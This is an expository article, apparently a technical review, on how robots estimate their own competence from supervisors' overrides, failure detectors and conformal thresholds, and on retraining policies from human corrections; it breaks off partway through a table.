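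The refined robot reached the right level of autonomy in roughly 100% of all states and over 90% of the states it visited. The unrefined robot stayed at about 93% of all states, but most of the map had no doors or crossings, and the robot could already drive unsupervised there. The difference is clearer in the number of signals the supervisor had to give, which had begun to level off by the 200th delivery for the refined robot but kept growing at a constant rate for the unrefined one.

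The researchers also tried the method on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. At first it took the shortest route and needed help with a pull door. After it added door type to its model, it went through a push door but then tried another pull door, because it couldn't yet tell whether the problem was pull doors in general or just the one it had met. After another refusal, it took a longer route that used only push doors. This shows that the method can run on a physical robot, but one small course gives little evidence of how often it would pick the wrong feature in a real building.

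In the 2022 article, Basich and colleagues tested refinement with three simulated supervisors of a self-driving car. The "cautious" one takes over in bad weather, especially at night. The "conscientious" one worries about holding up the vehicle behind. The "rushed" one takes over when the car waits too long or fails to go when it has priority. When the car had to pass an obstacle in the oncoming lane, it reached the right level in all or nearly all the states it visited, with fewer than 50 signals from each supervisor. The cautious and conscientious supervisors were also tested in the navigation task, where the car added only features that those supervisors used.

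Without refinement, the car passing the obstacle learned to hand over control in many situations it could have handled. This mistake is hard to undo, because a person who is already driving doesn't approve or override the car's actions.

These conditions are favourable for the method because each simulated supervisor followed fixed rules apart from some random noise, and every feature in those rules was either already in the car's model or on its list of inactive features. A real supervisor might react to something that is in neither, such as an engine noise or an argument earlier that day.

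### What two real drivers did

In the 2022 article, the two safety drivers supervised a prototype car and overrode it by braking or accelerating. Basich and colleagues correlated three types of override with 11 features in the car's model. They argue that the two drivers relied on different features, and that the model probably lacked some of the features they used. They support the second claim by noting that no correlation is greater than 0.4 in size.

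The paper's table contradicts this. For the second driver, one type of override has a correlation of −0.410 with one feature and −0.549 with another. The other 64 correlations are all below 0.4 in size. The −0.549 correlation is moderately strong, and in a simple linear fit that feature would account for about 30% of the variation in that type of override. The same correlation for the first driver is only −0.168, which supports the claim that drivers differ. However, the two drivers agree closely elsewhere. One feature has correlations of 0.375 and 0.384 with another type of override, and a different feature has −0.379 and −0.372. The table also gives the second driver identical figures for two different features, which may be a copying error.

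Weak correlations don't prove that features are missing. The drivers may have been inconsistent, or the car may have the right features but need to combine them. If a driver takes over only when the car has been waiting and there is also somebody behind, each feature may correlate weakly with overrides even though the two together predict them well. The refinement method can therefore search for sets of features as well as single ones.

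### When the missing feature is the operator

Sometimes the robot lacks information about the person rather than the door or the road. One operator may approve a crossing that another refuses, and the same operator may respond differently at the end of a shift. If the robot combines all their responses, the feedback will look random, and no feature of the crossing will explain it.

The contextual competence-aware system of Mahmud and colleagues adds the operators to the state, including whether each one is busy, tired or on a poor connection, for example. The state also includes shared conditions such as the weather and demand from other robots. The feedback profile then predicts how the current operator will respond given their current condition. The model also predicts how all these conditions will change, so the robot can plan to reach a difficult spot when a suitable operator is likely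 to be free.

In one example, a robot can reach a destination worth 100 by crossing ice, or one worth 10 by staying on normal ground. The robot would probably slide into the water on its own or with an apprentice operating it, but an expert can get it across the ice safely. On each trip, the robot is equally likely to get an expert or an apprentice.

The original model can't distinguish an expert operator from an apprentice, so it estimates that a human operator gets across the ice about half the time. The robot isn't allowed to go into the water, so it always heads for the destination worth 10, even though a half chance of reaching the one worth 100 across the ice has a higher expected value. The contextual system chooses the destination worth 10 only when it has an apprentice. With an expert, it drives itself over the normal ground and hands over control only for the ice.

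In a simulation of a drone photographing four sites, the contextual system learned the right level of autonomy in every state, while the original system did so in 78% of them. When Mahmud and colleagues gave both systems full knowledge of their competence, the contextual one scored lower on the photography (213 against 260) but used far less of the operators' time (a penalty of 24 against 144). In a simulated delivery service, the original system asked for help about twice as often as the contextual one.

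All of this assumes the robot always knows each operator's state. Mahmud and colleagues think a company running a fleet from a control room could reasonably collect this information. That is plausible for workload and connection quality, which the control software can measure. Tiredness is harder to measure, and an operator's mood or willingness to take risks is harder still. Mahmud and colleagues contrast their model with an earlier one by Costen and others, in which the robot has to infer an operator's state without ever observing it directly.

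The extra detail also needs more data. If three operators can each be fresh, tired or busy, there are nine combinations of operator and condition, so 90 signals at a crossing average ten per combination.

### Predicting an override is not the same as predicting danger

A robot may be able to predict every override without knowing why people override it. Basich and colleagues describe a car that waits behind an obstacle for oncoming traffic to pass. Waiting is safe, but when another vehicle pulls up behind, the person in the car feels pressured and takes over. Refinement would correctly identify the vehicle behind as the missing feature. The car would then predict overrides better without having learned anything about the danger of waiting.

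This could even make the car drive more dangerously, because the planner may accept a higher crash risk when a vehicle is behind. Suppose that, with a vehicle behind, the supervisor overrides 80% of waits and 10% of attempts to pull out. With the earlier costs of 1 for supervision and 10 for an override, waiting has an expected human-related cost of 9 and pulling out has a cost of 2. If a crash costs 1,000, and we ignore all later costs, the planner will pull out as long as this adds less than 0.7 percentage points to the chance of a crash. If the supervisor overrides only 5% of waits when nobody is behind, waiting costs 1.5, which is less than pulling out, so the planner waits.

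The simulated cautious supervisor causes the opposite problem. The weather has no effect on the car's driving in the simulation, but the supervisor takes over on snowy nights, so the car learns to give up control then. This is the right level of autonomy by the model's definition, and it is defensible because a supervisor who can't see well can't judge what the car is doing. But it doesn't show that the car drives worse in snow.

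Research on real drivers suggests that many takeovers reflect the driver's preferences. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) cites recordings of ordinary driving in which most driver-initiated takeovers were voluntary adjustments not prompted by other traffic. Individual drivers were consistent only in particular places. A driver might take over at the same few bends on the way to work but not at similar bends elsewhere. A robot that generalises from one crossing to all crossings with the same traffic and visibility could therefore learn a rule that the person doesn't follow. There is less research on motives than on failures. According to *Learning from Disengagements* (2025), a study of safety drivers who override remote drivers, research on takeovers from self-driving systems has often focused on how often they happen, in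 what conditions, and which technical faults cause them.

People also step in because a robot seems stuck. In the tunnel-exploration study by Jiang and colleagues, participants mostly watched for a robot that had stopped, slowed down or returned to places it had already been. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that novices reacted to clear signs such as a robot stopping, whereas experts gave it more time and stepped in when they saw inefficiency or failure. Some novices became more like the experts as they gained experience, so their early feedback would be a poor guide to their later feedback.

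The most detailed analysis is in *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about a training method. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. The researchers used a separately trained reference policy for each task to estimate how good any action was and how close the arm was to success. The arm's actions were about as good when people stepped in as when they didn't. People instead tended to take over after the arm's recent progress had stalled or reversed.

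The competence-aware model predicts feedback from the current state and the last level of autonomy. If people react to the last several seconds, the robot also needs a feature such as "time since last progress". Otherwise, people may override it in only one of two states that it represents as identical. People might also override a cautious robot that waits a long time at a crossing more often than one that pulls out too early, since pulling out doesn't look like being stuck.

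People's corrections weren't especially good, either. The researchers estimated that actions during takeovers would need about 3.2 times as many steps to reach the goal as the best action, compared with 1.9 times for human demonstrations. About 30% of the takeovers left the arm further from its goal. An override is therefore weak evidence that the person could do better, although the competence-aware model can allow for this if it records how takeovers turn out.

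Nobody in the study could get hurt, so it can't show how people respond to danger. Teegavarapu and colleagues also describe the participants as stepping in when they thought the robot was failing or making too little progress. If participants had been told to do that, the main finding is partly a result of the instructions. Even the researchers' progress-based model predicted interventions poorly. It caught about 61% of the real ones, but only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted happened. A model based on the quality of the robot's current action did worse, with only 11.4% of its predicted interventions happening.

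People interrupt software agents for different reasons too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use the company's AI agents, including the coding agent Claude Code. According to a summary by a software vendor, Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents?*, people supplied missing technical context in 32% of interruptions, stepped in because the agent seemed stuck or slow in 17%, and had enough help to continue alone in 7%. A system that counted every interruption as a failure would mislabel that last group.

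A designer could ask supervisors to give a reason after each override, such as "unsafe", "uncomfortable" or "too slow". The competence-aware model can handle extra signals, so the robot could use only the "unsafe" overrides to judge danger and use the others to choose its speed or route. Basich and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they were investigating a related signal, which would let people show that they lack knowledge or confidence themselves. Separating overrides by reason would leave fewer examples of each kind, and supervisors might give the wrong reason, such as pressing "unsafe" when they took over because cars were queuing behind.

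## How can a robot predict failures that no one has yet corrected?

A record of overrides covers only situations the robot has already encountered, even if supervisors give an accurate reason for every override. Suppose the campus robot makes its first delivery to a building with a glass entrance. It has no data on glass entrances, so the counting rule from the crossing example puts the chance of an override at its starting value of 50%. The robot could estimate the chance from similar places, but only if its planner describes the feature that matters, and "glass" may not be on the list of inactive features.

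Another drawback of counting is that the robot must have some collisions before it can learn about them. Researchers have tried four main ways to get an earlier warning.

| Method | Input | What the robot learns from | Output | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introspective perception | Camera images | Disagreements with a better sensor, logged failures | Where the cameras are likely to mislead it | Missing hazards that look unlike earlier ones |
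| Outcome checking | Predictions and measurements during the task | Simulated trips or past runs | Chance of finishing the task | Repeating the errors of its model of the world |
| Familiarity | Camera images | A person's answers about earlier places | Whether it knows the place and can work there | Treating a place that looks the same as equally easy |
| Runtime failure detection | The policy's plans, internal features or video | Mostly successful runs | An alarm during the task | Missing mistakes that the policy makes steadily |

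### Learning where the cameras go wrong

In introspective perception, a second model learns to predict the errors of the robot's perception. In *IVOA*, Rabiee and Biswas (2019) applied this to a robot that uses a pair of cameras to judge whether the floor ahead is clear. For training, they added a depth sensor and treated its readings as the truth. They labelled part of an image a false alarm if the cameras reported an obstacle where the sensor found clear floor, a miss if the cameras reported clear floor where the sensor found an obstacle, and correct if the two agreed. The second model learned from these examples to predict which outcome to expect in each small patch of a new image.

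Nobody has to label the images by hand, and a fleet needs only a few robots with the costly sensor, because the others can use the trained model. The data included about 6 million patches from more than 1.4 km of driving, and the model was tested on separate drives. It also estimated its own uncertainty by processing each patch 20 times with different parts of the network switched off. Discarding the most uncertain 30% of the data raised accuracy by 6%, to more than 96%. In use, a robot would still have to drive over those uncertain patches, go round them or ask someone.

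The most common causes of error were reflections and dark strips along the bottom of walls. Sunlight interferes with the depth sensor used for training, so outdoor training was possible only in weak sunlight. A delivery robot trained this way would have few examples of strong glare, which is one of the causes of error it most needs to predict.

In *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021), a robot plans its route on a map of places joined by stretches of path, each with a travel time and a chance of failure. One model picks out the parts of the image where the robot is likely to misjudge depth. A second model receives the image with everything else blanked out and predicts whether those parts will lead to a serious failure, such as a collision, or to one that a person could fix. The planner uses this prediction as the chance of failure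 on that stretch. The robot can therefore learn that a path is dangerous before it has an accident there.

The robot combines its predictions over several trips using odds, meaning the chance of failure divided by the chance of no failure:

new odds = old odds × odds from the latest image ÷ initial odds

Suppose the robot starts with a 1% chance of failure for every path, and on its first trip past a glass wall the model predicts 30%. The robot's estimate becomes 30%. If the model predicts 30% again on the next trip, the estimate rises to about 95%, because the formula treats the two images as independent evidence. But two pictures of the same wall in the same light are nearly identical, so the robot could become far too pessimistic and stop using a path that it can manage.

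The researchers compared their planner with one that counted past failures on each stretch. Both started in places that were new to them.

| Test | Tasks | Completed with prediction | Completed with counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot in a maze | 11 | 100% | 73% |
| Real robot on one floor of a building | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Simulated city | 100 | 97% | 83% |

In the simulation, prediction avoided 75 of about 78 failures and counting avoided 61. This is good evidence that prediction helps in a new place, though the comparison puts the counting planner at a disadvantage because it started with no data. That disadvantage should shrink as it covers the same map repeatedly.

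The prediction model was less impressive on its own, correctly predicting each type of failure slightly more than 70% of the time. Most of its errors involved causes that looked very different from those in the training data. Blanking out the rest of the image helped it in new places. A classifier that used whole images did about as well in the training environment but much worse elsewhere, perhaps because it had learned what the training streets looked like.

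A robot can also use such estimates at close range. The planner in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) rejects paths near parts of the scene where the perception model seems unreliable. If no safe path remains, the vehicle backs up slightly and turns away.

### Checking whether a trip is going as predicted

A robot can sometimes detect trouble without recognising its cause. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) proposed that a robot should reassess its chances of success whenever its observations stop matching its predictions, and tested the idea on a simulated delivery task. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* gives a fuller account and adds tests on a real robot.

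Before it sets off, the robot simulates the trip ten times and calculates its confidence, from 0 to 1, that it will arrive within a time limit. It also uses the simulated trips to predict where it should be at each moment. As it drives, it compares its position with the prediction once a second. If the two differ too much, it simulates the rest of the trip again, including any new obstacles it has detected, and reports its new confidence to the supervisor.

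The robot measures the mismatch by the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. Suppose the robot should have covered 4 m, with a standard deviation of 1 m, but has covered only 2 m. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, positions more than 2 m from the expected one, in either direction, have a total probability of about 4.6%. This is below a threshold of 5%, so a robot using that threshold would reassess.

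The robot doesn't reassess constantly because each reassessment took 46 seconds on average, compared with about 0.003 seconds for a check. A higher threshold made the reported confidence more accurate but used more computing time. Even a low threshold can cause unnecessary delays. If the predicted spread were exactly right, a 5% threshold would trigger a reassessment by chance on one check in 20, or about three times a minute for a single coordinate. The simulations kept the predicted spread to at least 1 m, which makes chance triggers rarer but also hides small deviations.

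In ten demonstrations with the real robot, a cardboard box blocked its path. The robot stopped, reassessed and reported "very bad confidence", so the supervisor drove it round the box. It then reported "very good confidence" and finished the trip. The supervisor was the article's first author, and the box carried a marker the robot could easily recognise. The demonstrations show that the parts work together, but they don't test whether ordinary supervisors would make better decisions.

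The main weakness is the simulation. If it leaves out ice, nothing prompts the robot to reassess until its wheels slip. Even then it may predict an easy trip, because the simulation still shows dry pavement ahead.

Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, trained a separate model to predict when a robot's forecast of success is wrong. The forecast itself comes from small programs that check the designers' assumptions, such as that the robot moves at the speed its controller requests. The robot compares the results with those from earlier runs to estimate its chance of success. The added model then estimates the chance that this forecast is correct, using four pieces of information:

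- how similar the current readings are to those from earlier runs
- how confident the forecast is
- how much of the predicted total cost the robot has already incurred
- how much of the task it has completed

If the robot forecasts success but the added model gives that forecast only a 30% chance of being right, the robot should plan on a 30% chance of success.

Cao and colleagues tested this on simulated navigation and on a real robot arm that arranged blocks. They measured calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. It fell from 9.2% to 0.7% for navigation and from 24.4% to 2.6% for the arm. Two standard recalibration methods also reduced the error substantially. But they adjust the probabilities without changing their order, so they can hardly improve the robot's ability to tell likely successes from likely failures.

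The paper measures that ability with a score on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For the arm, the original forecast scored 0.774 and the added model scored 0.948. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures how well the robot separates successes from failures and the other how well it separates correct forecasts from wrong ones. Giving the original forecast more training data raised its score to 0.985 for navigation, but only to 0.886 for the arm. The arm's calibration error was still 17.1%, so the case for the added model is stronger there.

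Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs extra data, costs that add up over the task, and a way to measure how much of the task is complete. Progress is easy to estimate for a delivery route but hard to define for a door that either opens or doesn't.

### Asking when a place is new

Instead of predicting how a task will go in a strange place, the robot can ask a person. Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020), in *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, have it turn each camera image into a list of numbers and measure the distance *d* to the most similar place it has seen before. The chance that it knows the current place is then:

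P(known) = exp(−d² / S²)

The researchers set S using a large collection of photographs of different kinds of places, so that a typical photograph and its closest match get a probability of 50%. If the distance between those two is 10, a place at distance 5 gets 84% and one at distance 20 gets 6%. If the probability is below a chosen threshold, the robot asks a person whether it is competent there. Otherwise, it reuses the answer for the most similar earlier place.

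The demonstration used recordings from a robot driving through an office building, and the task was to find people. A person said the robot was competent in the corridors, where people stood in plain view, but not in a lab room, where desks and chairs hid them. On a second pass, the robot recognised both kinds of place and didn't need to ask again. The paper shows how the method works but gives no figures for how often it makes mistakes.

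The robot can also start with general statements from an expert, such as that it isn't competent in nature. It then works out that a park looks like a forest and that forests are related to nature, so the statement may apply to parks too. This would give the campus robot a basis for predicting failures before it asks its first question.

One risk is that the robot applies a single answer to every place that looks similar. If a blue door gets a new lock, it still looks the same, so the robot will reuse yesterday's answer. A familiar scene may also be hard to judge. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) distinguishes errors that occur because a model has never seen anything similar from errors caused by noise or missing information. A robot may have seen thousands of shadows and still be unable to judge the distance to something in one. Methods that look only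 for novelty can't predict this second kind of error.

A detector can also make the opposite mistake and raise an alarm in a new situation that the robot can handle. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), two simulated mobile robots had to close boxes of sizes not used to train their policy. They succeeded in 41% of the runs, but three detectors based on familiarity raised an alarm in every successful run. A delivery robot that relied on such a detector might ask for help at every new building, including those it could enter alone.

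### Monitoring a learned policy while it acts

Agia's detector instead checks the policy's own plans for signs of trouble. The policy plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few, and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. If the overlapping parts keep changing, the robot may be switching between incompatible choices, such as passing a pedestrian on the left and then on the right. Some variation is normal because there may be two good ways to pass. The detector therefore samples many possible plans at each planning step and compares the distribution of their overlapping parts with that from the previous step. It adds up the differences over the run and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold.

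A robot can also be consistently wrong, for example by smoothly placing an object in the wrong spot. In tests dominated by such failures, the consistency detector caught only 44%. Agia therefore added a vision-language model, an AI model that can answer questions about images, to judge from video whether the robot was making progress. Together, the two detectors caught 93% of these failures.

The table gives results for erratic failures in the box-closing simulation and for a real robot pushing a chair. False alarms are a percentage of successful runs. The box-closing results have two times, one for familiar box sizes and one for changed sizes.

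| Task | Detector | Failures caught | False alarms | Mean time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box | Consistency | 99% | 6% | 7.2 s / 14.7 s |
| Closing a box | Video | 77% | 9% | 21.2 s / 21.0 s |
| Closing a box | Both | 100% | 13% | 5.5 s / 14.3 s |
| Pushing a chair | Consistency | 80% | 10% | 9.8 s |
| Pushing a chair | Video | 90% | 0% | 12.9 s |
| Pushing a chair | Both | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |

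Running both detectors catches more failures but can also produce more false alarms, as it did with the boxes. The chair results come from only ten failed and ten successful runs, so catching all ten failures would not be surprising even if the true detection rate were about 75%.

The times run from the start of each attempt, so they don't show how long a person would have to prevent any damage. Agia says the method detects failures as they happen and doesn't aim to predict them. The video model GPT-4o also took 14 seconds on average to respond, which may be fast enough for a robot stuck at a door but is far too slow for one rolling into traffic.

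False alarms matter more when failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails on 2% of its deliveries, and its detector catches every failure but also raises an alarm on 10% of successful deliveries. In 1,000 deliveries, the detector would raise 20 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only about one alarm in six would be correct.

Agia tested policies trained for particular tasks. Vision-language-action models are more general policies that follow instructions in ordinary language, and developers can't build a new detector for every instruction. *SAFE* (2025) therefore uses the model's internal features, which carry general information about whether a task is going well. It learns from several tasks how to convert these features into a single failure score, and it can detect failures on tasks that were not in its training data. The tests included both simulations and real robots. The alarm threshold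 was set using the training tasks, which limits what can be guaranteed about new ones.

### Choosing the threshold

Both Agia and the researchers behind SAFE set their thresholds with conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits how often a detector raises false alarms. In its simplest form, split conformal prediction, the designer sets aside some data that played no part in training the detector. Suppose the campus robot completes 20 such deliveries successfully, and the highest failure scores it reaches on them, in order, are:

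1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6, 2.7, 2.9, 3.0, 3.2, 3.5, 3.8, 4.1, 4.6, 5.8

To keep false alarms to 10% or less, the designer multiplies 21 (the number of scores plus one) by 0.9 and rounds up to get 19. The threshold is the 19th score, 4.6, and the robot raises an alarm whenever its score is above it.

This works because the next successful delivery's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 21 possible positions among the other scores. It causes a false alarm only if it lands in one of the top two, which has a probability of 2/21, or about 9.5%. The scores don't have to follow any particular distribution, and even a useless detector can meet this limit, though it will miss most failures.

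The number of deliveries restricts how strict the limit can be. Twenty deliveries are enough for a 5% limit if the designer uses the highest score, 5.8, as the threshold, but they are too few to set any threshold for a 1% limit. Agia used 50 successful runs for each simulated task but only ten for the chair, so the lowest limit this method could guarantee for the chair is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

The 10% limit is also an average over all the sets of 20 deliveries the designer might have collected. An unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low. The chosen threshold has about a 7% chance of having a true false alarm rate above 20%.

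The limit on false alarms also applies to an average across different situations. Suppose three quarters of the robot's deliveries use quiet crossings, where the false alarm rate is 2%, and the rest use busy ones, where it is 34%. The overall rate is 10%, which meets the limit, but the supervisor at a busy crossing would still get a false alarm on about one delivery in three.

None of this limits how many failures the robot misses, because the designer set the threshold using only successful deliveries. Agia points out that a guarantee about detecting failures would also require data from failed runs.

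Most importantly, the next delivery has to come from the same kind of situation as the original 20. A new building, a slipped camera, or a policy retrained on people's corrections can change the scores, and then the 10% limit no longer holds. Some methods adjust the threshold during use to allow for such changes.

### Using the threshold to decide when to ask

KnowNo, a method that Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies conformal prediction to a robot that uses a language model to choose what to do. The language model lists several possible actions and gives each a probability. The robot acts if only one is plausible enough, and asks a person to choose if several are.

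To decide what counts as plausible, the designer collects past instructions and records the right choice for each. The score for an instruction is one minus the probability that the language model gave to the right choice. If there are 20 instructions and the 19th lowest score is 0.75, the robot counts every option with a probability of at least 25% as plausible.

Say someone tells the campus robot to take a parcel to the chemistry entrance. If the language model assigns 55% to the east door, 35% to the west door and 10% to the loading bay, two options pass the threshold and the robot asks which door to use. If the model assigns 85% to the east door, the robot goes there without asking.

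For new instructions of the same kind, the remaining options will include the right one at least 90% of the time on average. If the person always answers correctly, the robot will make the right choice at least 90% of the time. This guarantee covers only the choice of action, so the robot may choose the right door and still fail to open it, or hit someone on the way.

The error rate can also be higher when the robot acts alone. Suppose the right choice is missing for ten out of 100 instructions, and the robot asks for help on 50. All ten could be among the other 50, in which case the robot would be wrong 20% of the time when it doesn't ask. The designer would need to measure that rate separately before letting the robot make those deliveries unsupervised.

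## What happens to self-assessment when corrections also retrain the robot?

Alarm thresholds, failure predictors and override counts all describe the policy that was running when the robot collected the data. This causes little trouble in a competence-aware system, where an override changes the robot's estimate of when it needs help but not how it drives. In many newer systems, engineers also use the takeover itself to retrain the policy, and the retrained robot may no longer make the recorded mistakes, or may make new ones.

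### From a takeover to a new policy

Suppose a supervisor is watching the campus robot roll towards a busy crossing. After six seconds the supervisor sees a van turning in, takes the controls, backs the robot onto the pavement, waits, and drives it across. The system labels the first four seconds as ordinary driving and everything after the takeover as a demonstration. It labels the two seconds before the takeover as a probable mistake, because something in them made the supervisor act.

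Once there are enough logs, engineers retrain the policy to imitate the demonstrations and give the marked seconds little or no weight. They can also train a failure predictor on the marked seconds as examples of danger. The new policy then goes into service, people correct it where it still fails, and the cycle repeats.

The two-second mark is a guess. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people often step in only after progress has stalled. The real mistake may therefore have come earlier, and the marked seconds may just show a robot standing still.

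The method goes back to DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011. A policy trained only on demonstrations has no training data from the situations its own mistakes lead to. If it drifts towards the kerb, it reaches a position no demonstrator was in, and it tends to do worse there. With DAgger, the robot runs its own policy, an expert supplies the right action for the situations it reaches, and the developer retrains the policy on these examples and all the earlier data. In theory, doubling the length of a task can quadruple the errors of a policy trained only on demonstrations, but only doubles them with DAgger.

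*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) sorts later methods by who decides when a person takes over. In HG-DAgger (2019), a person watches all the time and decides. In EnsembleDAgger (2019), the developer trains several policies, and the robot asks for help when they disagree. In ThriftyDAgger (2021), the robot asks for help when a situation is new or looks risky, within a budget for interventions. Sirius (2022) again has a person watch full time, but gives that person's corrections extra weight in retraining.

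The meaning of the override record depends on whether the human or the robot starts the takeovers. If the robot calls for help whenever its detector raises an alarm, the number of takeovers mostly measures how often the detector raises alarms. A competence model that counted these takeovers as overrides would feed the robot's own estimate back into itself, so the log should record who started each one.

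### Do people have to step in less often?

*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) lets a pool of operators look after several robot arms. Its detector, FLOAT, compares the policy's internal features during a run with those from each demonstration, and raises an alarm if even the closest demonstration is too different. The robot then joins a queue for a free operator. If it has dropped a mug or spilled marbles, the arm first returns to an earlier position while the operator puts the objects back, so that the correction can start from a situation the policy is likely to meet again.

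The researchers gave the policy 50 demonstrations of each of four tasks, such as hanging up a mug and folding a towel. They then ran three rounds of trials, retraining the policy after the first and second. The intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius.

The "greater than 2× reduction in human intervention rate" in the paper's abstract means that ARMADA's rate fell by more than twice as much as Sirius's. ARMADA's rate started higher, because a person has to put the objects back, so the larger fall doesn't show that it ended with fewer interventions than Sirius. The success rates are better evidence that the policy improved. ARMADA's rose by 25.9% on average, more than four times the gain for Sirius.

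Some failures persisted after the retraining. The policy still misjudged how a mug was turned or how deeply the gripper held a cup, and Yu and colleagues think that demonstrations of better movements can't fully correct perception errors. For failures like these, the override record from before the update remains a good guide.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EqC*, compared corrections the robot asked for with corrections a skilled operator chose to make. Both versions had the same controller and starting policy.

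| Task | Success before | After robot-requested corrections | After operator-chosen corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 0% | 96.7% | 58.3% |
| Folding a garment | 30% | 98.3% | 55.0% |

The robot needed only 30 recovery demonstrations for the blocks and 12 for the garment. A person who steps in when a robot seems stuck may prevent a failure without giving the robot the most useful training example. However, the only comparison described is with a skilled operator, and other people might choose better or worse times to step in.

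They also tried replacing the person with an agent powered by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which practised on the garment task and then took over whenever the robot raised an alarm. Adding six of the agent's recoveries to the 18 original demonstrations raised the success rate from 30% to 100% (20 out of 20 trials). Under the counting rule from the crossing example, 20 trials without a failure still leave a 5% chance that the true failure rate is above 13%. Because the robot decides when it needs help and the agent provides it, this arrangement also records no human judgement, so a competence model that learns from human overrides would get no new data.

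### When the correction is a poor example

Imitating people's corrections can make a robot worse. *ROVE* (2026), by researchers at XPENG Robotics and three universities, studied a humanoid robot with dexterous hands that erased a whiteboard and put bread into a toaster. To take over, an operator wearing motion-capture equipment has to match the robot's posture when the robot may already be close to failure. Even skilled operators hesitated at first or pulled the robot's hand back. When the researchers retrained the policy with HG-DAgger, which copies everything the operator does, the retrained policy did worse on both tasks than the one trained on demonstrations alone.

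Other systems therefore try to estimate which parts of a correction are worth copying. In *π*0.6* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence combines demonstrations, the robot's own runs and remote corrections. It trains a value function, a model that estimates how well a run will go from a given moment, and refits it on data from each deployment. The policy learns to prefer actions that the value function scores as improvements. The company says robots trained this way could fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso.

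*ROVE* builds on this approach by dividing each intervention into the robot's run, the operator's adaptation and the recovery. The penalty is 1 point for each ordinary step and 500 for a failed run. The end of the adaptation phase also carries a 500-point penalty, so the value function rates the approach to failure and the operator's first fumbling movements as bad, and what comes after them as recovery. Over three rounds, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% for the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% for the toaster.

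The value function is also deliberately optimistic. Suppose that half the runs from a certain state end with a total of −100 and half with −500. An ordinary value function would settle on the average, −300. *ROVE* gives more weight to results that are better than expected. If it gave them a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.2, the estimate *v* would settle where the two balance:

0.8 × (−100 − *v*) = 0.2 × (*v* + 500)

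This gives *v* = −180. The optimism makes sense for training, because the policy should aim for the good recoveries rather than the average of good and bad ones. But using the same number for self-assessment would be a mistake. A campus robot deciding whether to cross alone needs to account for how often the crossing goes badly, which this estimate understates by design.

After studying how people intervene, Teegavarapu and colleagues developed Q-OIL, a training method that treats corrections as hints. The robot learns by trial and error. It gets a reward for finishing the task and a bonus for each step during which a person was correcting it. The bonus encourages it to try what people do, and a separate part of the training nudges it towards their actions. The bonus has less effect as interventions become rarer.

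A simple bonus for being corrected would also teach a robot to value the mistakes that caused the correction, because trial-and-error learning passes credit back to earlier actions. Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this with two value functions. The first learns only from the task reward. The second adds the bonus for the current step but takes its estimate of future task reward from the first, so the bonus can't spread back to the mistakes. In simulations and on real robots, the method achieved success rates 10–50% higher than competing methods.

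Another reason not to copy people too closely is that the final policies often chose different actions from the human corrections, although both succeeded about 70–80% of the time. For example, a person might grasp an object from the left while the robot has learned to grasp it from the right. Forcing the robot to imitate both grasps could leave it hesitating between them.

For self-assessment, the value function without the bonus is the better starting point, because the one with the bonus assigns a higher value to a moment if a person was in control.

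### How much of the old record still counts?

A good demonstration stays useful when the policy changes. If a supervisor once showed the robot a good way to wait for a van, that way is still good after retraining, so developers can keep training on corrections from every round. An override count is different because it describes what an older policy did.

Suppose supervisors took over 8 times in 40 attempts at a crossing before an update, and not once in the 5 attempts since. If the robot pools the two records, the counting rule gives an override rate of (8 + 1) / (45 + 2) = 9/47, or 19%. If it restarts the record at the update, the rate is (0 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 1/7, or 14%. The restarted estimate is lower but far less certain. Its one-sided 95% upper bound is 39%, so there is a 5% chance that the true rate is higher. The pooled record has an upper bound of 29%, but this is valid only if the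 update did not affect the robot's performance at this crossing.

Five attempts in a row without help are weak evidence that a robot has improved. A robot that still needed help on 20% of its attempts would have such a run about a third of the time. Yet the run could bring its estimated need for help down to 14%, below the 15% limit for unsupervised driving in the navigation simulation by Basich and colleagues. If the robot restarted its record after each of three updates that changed nothing, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one restart began with five attempts without help. The robot could then qualify to cross alone just because engineers kept updating it.

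Pooling is more dangerous when an update has made the robot worse. If supervisors had taken over in none of the 40 attempts before the update but in 2 of the 5 after it, the pooled estimate would be 3/47, or 6%, while the restarted estimate would be 3/7, or 43%. The pooled estimate would make the robot look ready to cross alone even though its new policy had started to fail.

A designer can also keep part of the old record by multiplying its counts by a weight between 0 and 1. The table applies this to the first example. The last column shows the total number of clean attempts after the update needed to bring the estimate below 15%.

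| Weight on old record | Old record counts as | Estimated override rate | 95% upper bound | Clean attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pooled) | 8 in 40 | 19.1% | 29% | 19 |
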